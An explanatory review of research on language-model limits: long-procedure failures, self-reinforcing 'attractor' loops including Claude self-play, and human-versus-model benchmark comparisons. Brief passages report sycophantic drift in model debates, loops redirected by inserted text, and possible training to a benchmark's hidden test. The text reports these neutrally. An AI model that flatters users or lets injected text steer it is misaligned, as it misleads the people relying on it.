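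On easy puzzles, models without long thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure did not prevent the collapse in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the models had not acquired problem-solving skills that generalize.

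*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test had confused reasoning with writing out long lists. The table compares the two for the Tower of Hanoi, assuming the limit of about 64,000 tokens that applied to Claude and DeepSeek. The last column shows the chance that a model solves the puzzle perfectly if it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

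| Disks | Moves | Tokens available per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 504 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 251 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 16 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 | practically zero |

With 15 disks, no model could have written out the moves within the limit. But performance was already deteriorating at around eight disks, where the limit left ample room. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models solve the puzzle in smaller stages and still found failures at about that size. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B, answering without long thinking, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, long before it could run out of space. Its answer ended at move 63 with the puzzle marked as solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

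The reply also described a preliminary test in which several models were asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they knew the procedure, but it is limited evidence of reasoning because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

The objection about unsolvable cases is stronger. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' failure to solve these cases as errors. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* restricted the test to solvable cases, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues' result for three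 pairs still stands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve that puzzle, which takes 11 moves, although it could complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi. This contrast supports the reply's point that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original one, which is that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without help, even a simple one they knew. In late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues showed how much of this failure comes from accumulated errors. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

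When a single prompt contains several competition problems, some leading models of 2026 solve the last one about as well as they would if it were the only one, but others still do noticeably worse. A model that can write and run a program can avoid the difficulty of long puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. Many other long tasks can't be solved by a program, and an early mistake in them can still spoil everything that follows.

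## Experiments that feed models their own output

A model's habits can build up over a long task, just as its mistakes can. If a model keeps receiving its own output as input, a slight preference for certain words or subjects may grow until it dominates the text. Researchers have studied this by having models repeatedly paraphrase their own output and by having two models talk to each other. Many of these loops end in a recurring pattern.

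### Fixed points, cycles and basins

The word "attractor" comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of applying a rule over and over. The table shows the main possibilities with three simple rules, each applied first to 0.5 and then repeatedly to its own result.

| Step | Square the number | Square it and subtract 1 | Square it and subtract 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
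| 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.44 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.81 | −0.87 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.35 | −1.24 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −0.99 | −1.69 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.85 |

Repeatedly squaring a number between −1 and 1 leads to 0, which is a fixed point, meaning a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Repeatedly squaring and subtracting 1 can lead to a limit cycle, in which the values alternate between 0 and −1. Starting at 1.5 leads to this cycle, but starting at 2 gives 3, 8, 63 and ever larger numbers. The cycle's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, which here includes almost every number between about −1.62 and 1.62.

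Repeatedly squaring a number and subtracting 2 is chaotic. Starting from 0.5, the values stay between −2 and 2 but never settle, and a tiny change in the starting value soon makes a large difference. At step 10, the value is 0.85 when starting from 0.5 and −0.18 when starting from 0.501.

In a text loop, the rule P is a model with an instruction such as "paraphrase this", and each state T is a text:

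T(n+1) = P(T(n))

If the model always picks the most probable token and its texts have a maximum length, the number of possible texts is finite. The loop must therefore eventually return to an earlier text, and from then on it repeats forever. There are so many possible texts that this could take longer than anyone could wait. Surprisingly, models often begin to repeat themselves within a few rounds.

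Some researchers use "attractor" for a process inside a model as it reads a single prompt. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom, which share few words, produce similar activations by layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the layers act like a rule that pulls all prompts about one subject toward the same region, which they call a concept attractor. This is a hypothesis, and it matches the mathematics of attractors only loosely, because each layer has its own weights, so no single rule is repeated. The process also doesn't feed output back into the input, so evidence for concept attractors is little evidence of what happens when models are fed their own output.

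### Repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds, with each round's output used as the next round's input. The versions tended to alternate between two forms, even though most sentences have many possible paraphrases. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

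To measure this, the researchers used the edit distance d, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one insertion, for example, which gives 1/4 if we divide by the length of the longer word. Their periodicity score compares each version with the one from two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_(M−2))] / (M − 2)

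M is the number of rounds, so 15 rounds give 13 comparisons. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1.

| Model | Periodicity on English sentences |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |

A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the version from each round with all the others. The even-numbered versions resembled one another, and so did the odd-numbered ones, as they would in a two-step cycle.

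The period is probably two because paraphrasing is reversible. If a model most often replaces "start" with "begin", then "start" is likely to be a good replacement for "begin". Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a paragraph into another language and back. When they showed the model both the current and previous versions and required the new one to differ from each, the period became three.

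The cycles were hard to break. They continued when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models. The second result suggests that different models tend towards similar wordings, perhaps because they learned from similar text. A higher temperature made the versions differ more, but they still alternated, and raising it further produced nonsense. Asking for more varied grammar reduced the periodicity of GPT-4o-mini on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, about half the distance between a text and its direct paraphrase. When the researchers edited 5% of the text after each round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the periodicity only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

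In each round the model wrote ten candidates and the researchers kept the most probable one, which made convergence more likely. Picking a candidate at random reduced the periodicity with little loss of meaning. Picking the least probable one also reduced it, but the text drifted from its original meaning.

Randomness had a larger effect in a later experiment. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase each of the opening sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news articles 50 times in succession. When Qwen2.5-7B always picked the most probable token, in one case it alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" from the first round. Models produced many more distinct sentences when they sampled tokens at random. Longer starting sentences also usually led to more variety. In a separate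 test with whole paragraphs, exact repetition was uncommon within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often came back.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Geng and colleagues counted exact repeats, whereas Wang and colleagues measured similarity. Changing a single word prevents an exact repeat, so a loop can keep producing new sentences that stay close to the same two forms.

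### How the instruction and the memory affect a loop

Whether a loop settles depends on the instruction. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two loops of 50 rounds on a small DeepSeek model, both starting from a sentence about music connecting people across cultures. In one, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural, and in the other it had to summarize the text and then negate its main idea.

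Tacheny measured how similar the versions were in meaning, on a scale adjusted to match human judgments. In the rewriting loop, the average similarity between consecutive versions was above 0.85, and after round 20 the text stayed within one small region. In the negation loop, the average was below 0.5, the text soon had almost nothing to do with music, and no stable region appeared. The experiment used one model and one starting sentence, so it is only a demonstration, but we would expect this result because the first loop's instruction is to keep the meaning and the second's is to reverse it every time.

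The wording of the instruction seems to matter less than the task. Geng and colleagues compared two prompts that both asked for a rephrasing. Switching prompts changed the number of distinct sentences much less than switching between sampling tokens randomly and always picking the most probable one.

A true attractor should also withstand disturbance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested this mainly with GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops. He grouped the texts into clusters by similarity, inserted extra text into a loop, and checked whether it ended in the same cluster as an undisturbed copy. In loops that added each output to a growing transcript, inserting about 40 tokens of well-chosen text (roughly two sentences) was enough to make half the pairs end in different clusters.

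That figure overstates the effect of the insertion. Two undisturbed loops with the same starting text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model chose its tokens at random. With 400-token insertions, the largest in this test, the rate rose to about 67%, so the insertion itself accounted for at most 32 percentage points.

The effect lasted more often when the program kept more of the loop's history. When the program kept only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of loops were outside their original cluster at the end after a 400-token insertion. When it kept the whole history, this rose to about 50%, and to 75% to 80% with a 1,500-token insertion. Many of these loops had by then moved again, out of the cluster that the insertion first pushed them into.

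Loops in which each output replaces the previous text looked much more fragile, but only because the inserted text became the new state. When Kaplanski let the model see the insertion without overwriting the state, just 12% to 32% of these loops switched. A loop's stability therefore depends partly on the surrounding program, and an outsider may be able to redirect one program much more easily than another that uses the same model.

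### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In self-play, a program passes messages between two copies of the same model. The best-known results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each, with minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their existence. They then thanked and praised each other at length. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss"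 attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

The pattern also appeared in audits for dangerous behaviour, even though the auditor gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended in short verses with Buddhist phrases.

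The length of the conversations was partly responsible. When Anthropic let the copies end a conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually had not reached the spiritual stage. Much of the strangest text therefore came after the point where the copies would have stopped if allowed to.

Anthropic's researchers had not been looking for this pattern. Kyle Fish, who set up the conversations, and a colleague told Asterisk in the interview *Claude Finds God* that they were surprised to find it in unrelated experiments and could only guess at its cause.

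### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of Claude and reported the results in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model again had 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself. The table gives characteristic endings for four of the models.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
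| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji sent back and forth | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The spiritual ending did not occur in any model from the 4.5 generation on. Consciousness was the main subject of 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but of fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, and half of Mythos Preview's were about its uncertainty over its own experience. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 used 0.2.

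In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye. Each then promised to let the other have the last word, but they kept exchanging farewells and emoji. In some other conversations, the copies began with a small task they had invented but dropped it within a few turns.

The 32% figure for Opus 4.1 does not show that it was less prone to the spiritual pattern than Opus 4, because Anthropic used different opening instructions in 2026 and may have classified the endings differently.

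A model can also drift like this without a second model. Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview responded when a user repeatedly sent only "hi". After about seven confused replies, it usually began an elaborate story or a running joke, which it expanded over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not list a self-play experiment among its tests, and neither does its *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5. These two later cards therefore do not extend the comparison.

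### Debates within and between models

Other models besides Claude also have characteristic endings. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models from six developers hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the result reflected the speaker more than the topic. A model's endpoint is the resulting list for its last message.

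To find out whether each model had its own region of endpoints, they calculated a basin separation score:

S(A) = (average squared distance from A's endpoints to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance from A's endpoints to their own centre)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping took scores above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate, but this score can never be below 1, even for regions that overlap completely. Suppose two models each have one endpoint at −1 and one at 1 on a line. The average squared distance to the centre is 1. The squared distances between the two models' endpoints are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the score is 2 even though the endpoints are identical. Four of the eight models in the study scored below 2.

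Other results in the study are better evidence. All the debates between copies began in about the same region, and the models moved apart over the following turns. When the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds, the models returned to similar regions. The models also moved apart when they discussed the topic without sides to defend.

When two different models debated, each usually ended closer to the other's region than when it debated itself, but often by different amounts. Suppose that on a line, model A ends at 0 when it debates itself and model B ends at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 2 and B at 5. A moved 20% of the way toward B, and B moved 50% of the way toward A, so A has the stronger pull. The gap between them shrank from 10 to 3, or by 70%.

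In the real debates, the gap shrank by an average of 23.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, an average of 27% of the way toward its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, 67% of the way. The models also moved off the line between the two regions by about 80% of its length, so a debate was far from a simple compromise between two styles.

Part of this apparent influence could be chance. If a model's endpoint in one debate with itself is unusually far from the other models' endpoints, its next one will probably be closer to them, whoever its partner is. Models with more variable endpoints would then seem easier to influence. But a direct comparison of the messages supports the claim of unequal influence. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more than they had in debates with copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini's partners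 became more flattering.

### Explanations for the drift

The simplest explanation is that a small bias accumulates. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, which made it "kind of a hippie" with a slight tendency to bring up spiritual subjects. Two copies would then reinforce this tendency in each other.

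Suppose that 1% of the first message is spiritual in tone and that each reply multiplies this share by 1.1. The share would be 1.9% after 7 replies, 17% after 30 and 97% after 48. This fits the timing of the Claude conversations, which had usually not become spiritual by turn 7 but mostly had by turn 30. But the growth rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each reply multiplied the share by 1.01 instead, it would be 1.3% after 30 replies.

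The bias also accumulates only if each reply follows the previous message closely. Suppose each reply keeps some of the previous message's spiritual share and adds two percentage points. If it keeps 90%, the share levels off at 20%, because 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20. If it keeps half, the share levels off at 4%. A person who changes the subject also reduces how much carries over, which may be why ordinary conversations rarely end in spiritual verse.

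Accumulation doesn't explain why only some biases grow. When Ko and Geiping's models discussed a proposal without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support instead of growing steadily more extreme.

Text prediction may produce repetition by itself. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for the model to predict. Over the rounds of paraphrasing, each version became easier to predict from the one before it, and the earlier version became almost as easy to predict from the later one. The model was given only the latest version, so it could not have copied from earlier rounds, and the cycle must have come from its preferences among wordings. In self-play, the model is given the whole transcript, so it can also copy earlier messages. Once both instances have sent several single emoji, another emoji is the most probable next message. This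 convincingly explains endings that consist of repetition, but it does not explain why Claude Opus 4 turned to Sanskrit first.

Another explanation is that the helpful-assistant role a model learns in post-training may weaken in a long conversation with no user to help.

Lu and colleagues found evidence for this in 2026 by recording the activations of open-weight models as they played a wide range of characters. The activations varied mainly with how much a character resembled the usual assistant, and the researchers called this direction of variation the Assistant Axis. When they pushed the activations far from the assistant end, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. In the pretrained versions, the assistant end of the same direction was associated more with characters such as consultants and coaches than with spiritual ones. Ko and Geiping connect this work with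 attractors and suggest that, without a human partner, a model's character moves toward whatever its training reinforced most.

The mystical style suggests a possible connection with Claude Opus 4, but Lu and colleagues did not study Claude, and neither of the two system cards with self-play results reports where the model was on such an axis during the conversations. The explanation would be much stronger if holding the activations near the assistant end prevented the spiritual ending.

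The change across Claude generations helps distinguish between these explanations. The newer models also learned by predicting text, and Anthropic tested them in much the same way. They still often ended in some kind of repetition, but the spiritual content disappeared. This suggests that long conversations without a task tend to become repetitive, and that the form of the repetition depends on how the developer trained the model.

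Post-training is the most likely source of the difference, since it does the most to shape a model's character. The comparison can't prove this, because pretraining data and other parts of the design may have changed between generations. Later models' training data may also have included descriptions of the spiritual bliss state. A proper test would be to give copies of one pretrained model different kinds of post-training and compare the endings.

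### Whether these are really attractors

Some of the researchers warn against taking the word "attractor" too literally. Tacheny says that he defines it in a new way, based on measurements of similarity, and that nobody can check whether a language model meets the conditions of the classical stability theorems. His loops also lasted only 50 rounds, so a text that seemed settled might have changed later.

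The objection is even stronger for conversations. In a loop that keeps its whole history, every turn lengthens the transcript, so the complete state can never repeat. Only a summary of it can recur, such as the style of the last message. Random sampling also makes the idea of a basin less exact. In Kaplanski's undisturbed loops, the same starting text led to different clusters about a third of the time, so a starting point has a probability of reaching each ending instead of belonging to a single basin.

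A common ending is not necessarily an attractor. The LessWrong forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* collects odd endings from many models. One reader doubted that a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to be the facilitator showed an attractor. The reader also noticed that the two copies seemed to know from the start that they were both AI systems. The opening instructions may have caused this, in which case the ending would be weak evidence of the model's own tendencies.

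A pattern is an attractor in more than a metaphorical sense if it appears from many different starting points and returns after a disturbance. Paraphrase cycles meet both conditions reasonably well, since they appeared across a thousand sentences and largely survived changes of wording. The spiritual state of Claude Opus 4 meets the first, because it appeared in audits as well as in open conversation, but Anthropic did not report interrupting it to see whether it came back.

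Models can also behave more like the chaotic rule. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the embeddings of a prompt and tracked the model's activations as it worked through its answer. The paths stayed close for a while and then jumped apart, but remained within bounds. This is compatible with the paraphrase cycles, because small differences can grow over the many tokens of a long answer, whereas a paraphrase has to stay close to the original text.

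### Long conversations with people

Most evidence on drift in long conversations comes from simulated users, because researchers can run thousands of them under the same conditions. According to Ko and Geiping, Li and colleagues found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted noticeably from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. Liu and colleagues found that the errors a model makes by agreeing with a user build up over several turns.

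How far a model drifts depends on the subject of the conversation as well as its length. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with programming, but drifted away when users asked them to reflect on their own nature or were emotionally vulnerable. Drift with vulnerable users is more worrying, because they may depend most on the model staying steady. The researchers made the models' behaviour more stable by limiting how far the activations could move along the axis.

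Data from real users suggests that extreme emotional language is rare in everyday use. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of an unfinished version of the model. It found signs of extreme happiness in 0.71% of them, mostly where the user and the model were working on something creative or discussing philosophy, and signs of distress in 0.55%. Because Anthropic was looking for emotional expressions, it could have missed slower changes, such as a model agreeing more with a user over several weeks.

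## Comparisons with human performance in tests and at work

Two copies of Claude that keep saying goodbye to each other seem odd because two people would have stopped. Jaggedness is also judged by comparison with people, so researchers measure it by giving people and models the same tasks. The results become outdated quickly, and some gaps that were very large in early 2026 have since closed.

### The jaggedness index

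Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a single number for how uneven a model is. They first put the model's score on each task on a human scale:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. Morris and colleagues cut off values beyond a limit, such as 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not dominate the result. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z's over all N tasks:

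J = √[((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N]

where z̄ is their average. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of 0, so a model that is uniformly bad counts as smooth.

The worked example uses two tasks, AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics competition with 15 problems. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. People averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

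| Model | AIME score | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. J fell because Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration, and two tasks cannot show much more than that. If we add a third task on which both models are one standard deviation below people, J becomes 1.41 for the older model and 1.34 for the newer one, and most of the improvement disappears. The choice of tasks therefore strongly affects the index. Morris and colleagues suggest taking tasks from a theory of human cognition, a list of practical skills, or records of what people use models for, but these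 sources could easily give different rankings.

The choice of human baseline matters just as much. People who take the AIME have qualified through an earlier competition, while the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults took the AIME and solved one problem on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about eight standard deviations above them. The limit would reduce this to 3, and J would be 2.01 instead of 1.50, even though the model's answers would be the same.

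Tasks that nearly everyone can do cause a different problem, because human scores vary so little that a few errors can give a model a very low z. If people averaged 99% with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scored 96%, or one error in 25 tries, would get a z of −3, the lowest possible value.

### Games without instructions

The gap with human performance closed fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game has at least six levels and is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so knowledge from text would help as little as possible.

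The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people needed the first time they saw it. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. People could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026.

The next figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) and the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

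| Time in 2026 | Leading score with the standard setup | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.51% | Best model at launch |
| July | 7.78% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Early December | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The setup has a large effect on scores. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, the program also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets long. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively.

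OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to keeping the model's reasoning and compressing the record. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of one game, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

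Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure further. They had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to its parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the standard setup. However, they also reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat.

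Models therefore scored low in the spring partly because they had to play without their earlier reasoning, which no human player had to do. But scores with the standard setup rose too, so the models also improved. By September, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted setup needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, though its best run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, written in its own shorthand.

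How far this ability extends beyond such games is less clear. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for a secret test by having it invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. The paper suggests that this happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier ARC puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, referred to colours by the numbers used in those puzzles, although its prompt mentioned neither the puzzles nor the numbering. The same method would suit games with clear wins and losses. Scores near 100% therefore show that models can now learn new games of this type as efficiently as people do, but they are weaker evidence that models can handle unfamiliar situations in general.

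### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a broader test, built from real projects that freelancers had been paid to do in fields such as design, architecture and animation. AI agents receive the same brief and files as the freelancers, and evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

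That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. However, a project counts only if all of it is good enough, and all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. The best model still falls short of the professional on more than half the projects.

GPT-6 Astra's results show that performance on one test can be a poor predictor of performance on another. It was almost perfect on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, but it failed at nearly four in five freelance projects.

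### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Two tests of research judgment with similar names also gave opposite results. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each person or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computation in its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

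*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how often models agree with experts about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

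With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. The best result from August is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that a model prefers bad proposals. We also can't conclude that models have become worse since August. But the results show no sign of the rapid progress that TasteVal found, even though the newer models are much stronger at most other things.

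The difference in feedback could explain this. When a model runs an experiment, it can use the result to choose the next one. In TASTE, the model sees two documents and must predict an expert's opinion, without any result to learn from. The experts' opinions are also an imperfect standard, since people are estimated to disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

### Reading clocks

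Clock reading is a popular example of a simple task that models fail at, and it was a good example in 2025. On ClockBench, a set of analogue clock pictures published that September, people read the time correctly in 89.1% of cases, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 13.3%. That model is now several generations old, so its score is poor evidence that current models fail.

Most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were on questions about pictures, so vision was still a relative weakness in November 2026. But a new test would be needed to support a claim that the best models can't read a clock.

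### The consultant experiment of 2023

The word "jagged" became common after a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 small tasks in inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced results that graders rated more than 40% higher. The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The notes contained details that changed what the figures meant. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% and 70% in the two groups with GPT-4.

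The researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong and a careful consultant would get right, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks were. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well find the details in the notes. The more durable finding is that many consultants relied on GPT-4 where it made their answers worse, since both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting work.

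### Why a good average can mislead

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a mathematical reason why users have this problem. He compares a model to a bridge. The pylons are questions that the model can answer correctly, and between them it has to guess from the nearest ones, so long spans are dangerous. Suppose the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is

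0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would wrongly trust the engineer's average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

In the full model, the pylons stand at random places, with λ of them per unit of length. The expected squared error in a gap of length X is X/6. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap suggests. The user's gain from relying on the model for a task is

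gain = 1 − error / q

where q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high if mistakes are cheap or easy to notice. A user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones in advance should rely on the model only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

If the average gap is 3, for example, the expected error is 1. A user with a q of 0.8 would lose 0.25 per task on average, although a calculation from the average gap would give a gain of about 0.38. If this user could see the expected error of each answer and ignored the model whenever that error was above 0.8, the model would be worth using. Better information about where a model fails can therefore make it useful without any change to the model.

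Gans also uses the bridge to explain why surprising failures continue as models improve. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance the user crosses. This result depends on his assumption that new knowledge does not change the pattern of gaps. A developer who put new pylons in the middle of the longest spans would make the span lengths more even.

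The bridge model also assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Real requests probably cluster where training data is plentiful, so many users may have a better experience than the model implies. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), also by Gans, allows for such clustering and concludes that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organization's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

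Suppose a benchmark has four equally large categories, and a model's error rates on them are 2%, 2%, 2% and 30%, for an average of 9%. The model would make errors in 21.6% of cases at a company with 70% of its work in the difficult category and the rest in the others, but in 3.4% of cases at a company with 5% of its work in the difficult category. Gans therefore recommends that developers publish scores for each category, so that organizations can weight them by their own work.

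### Rewards for answers that a program can check

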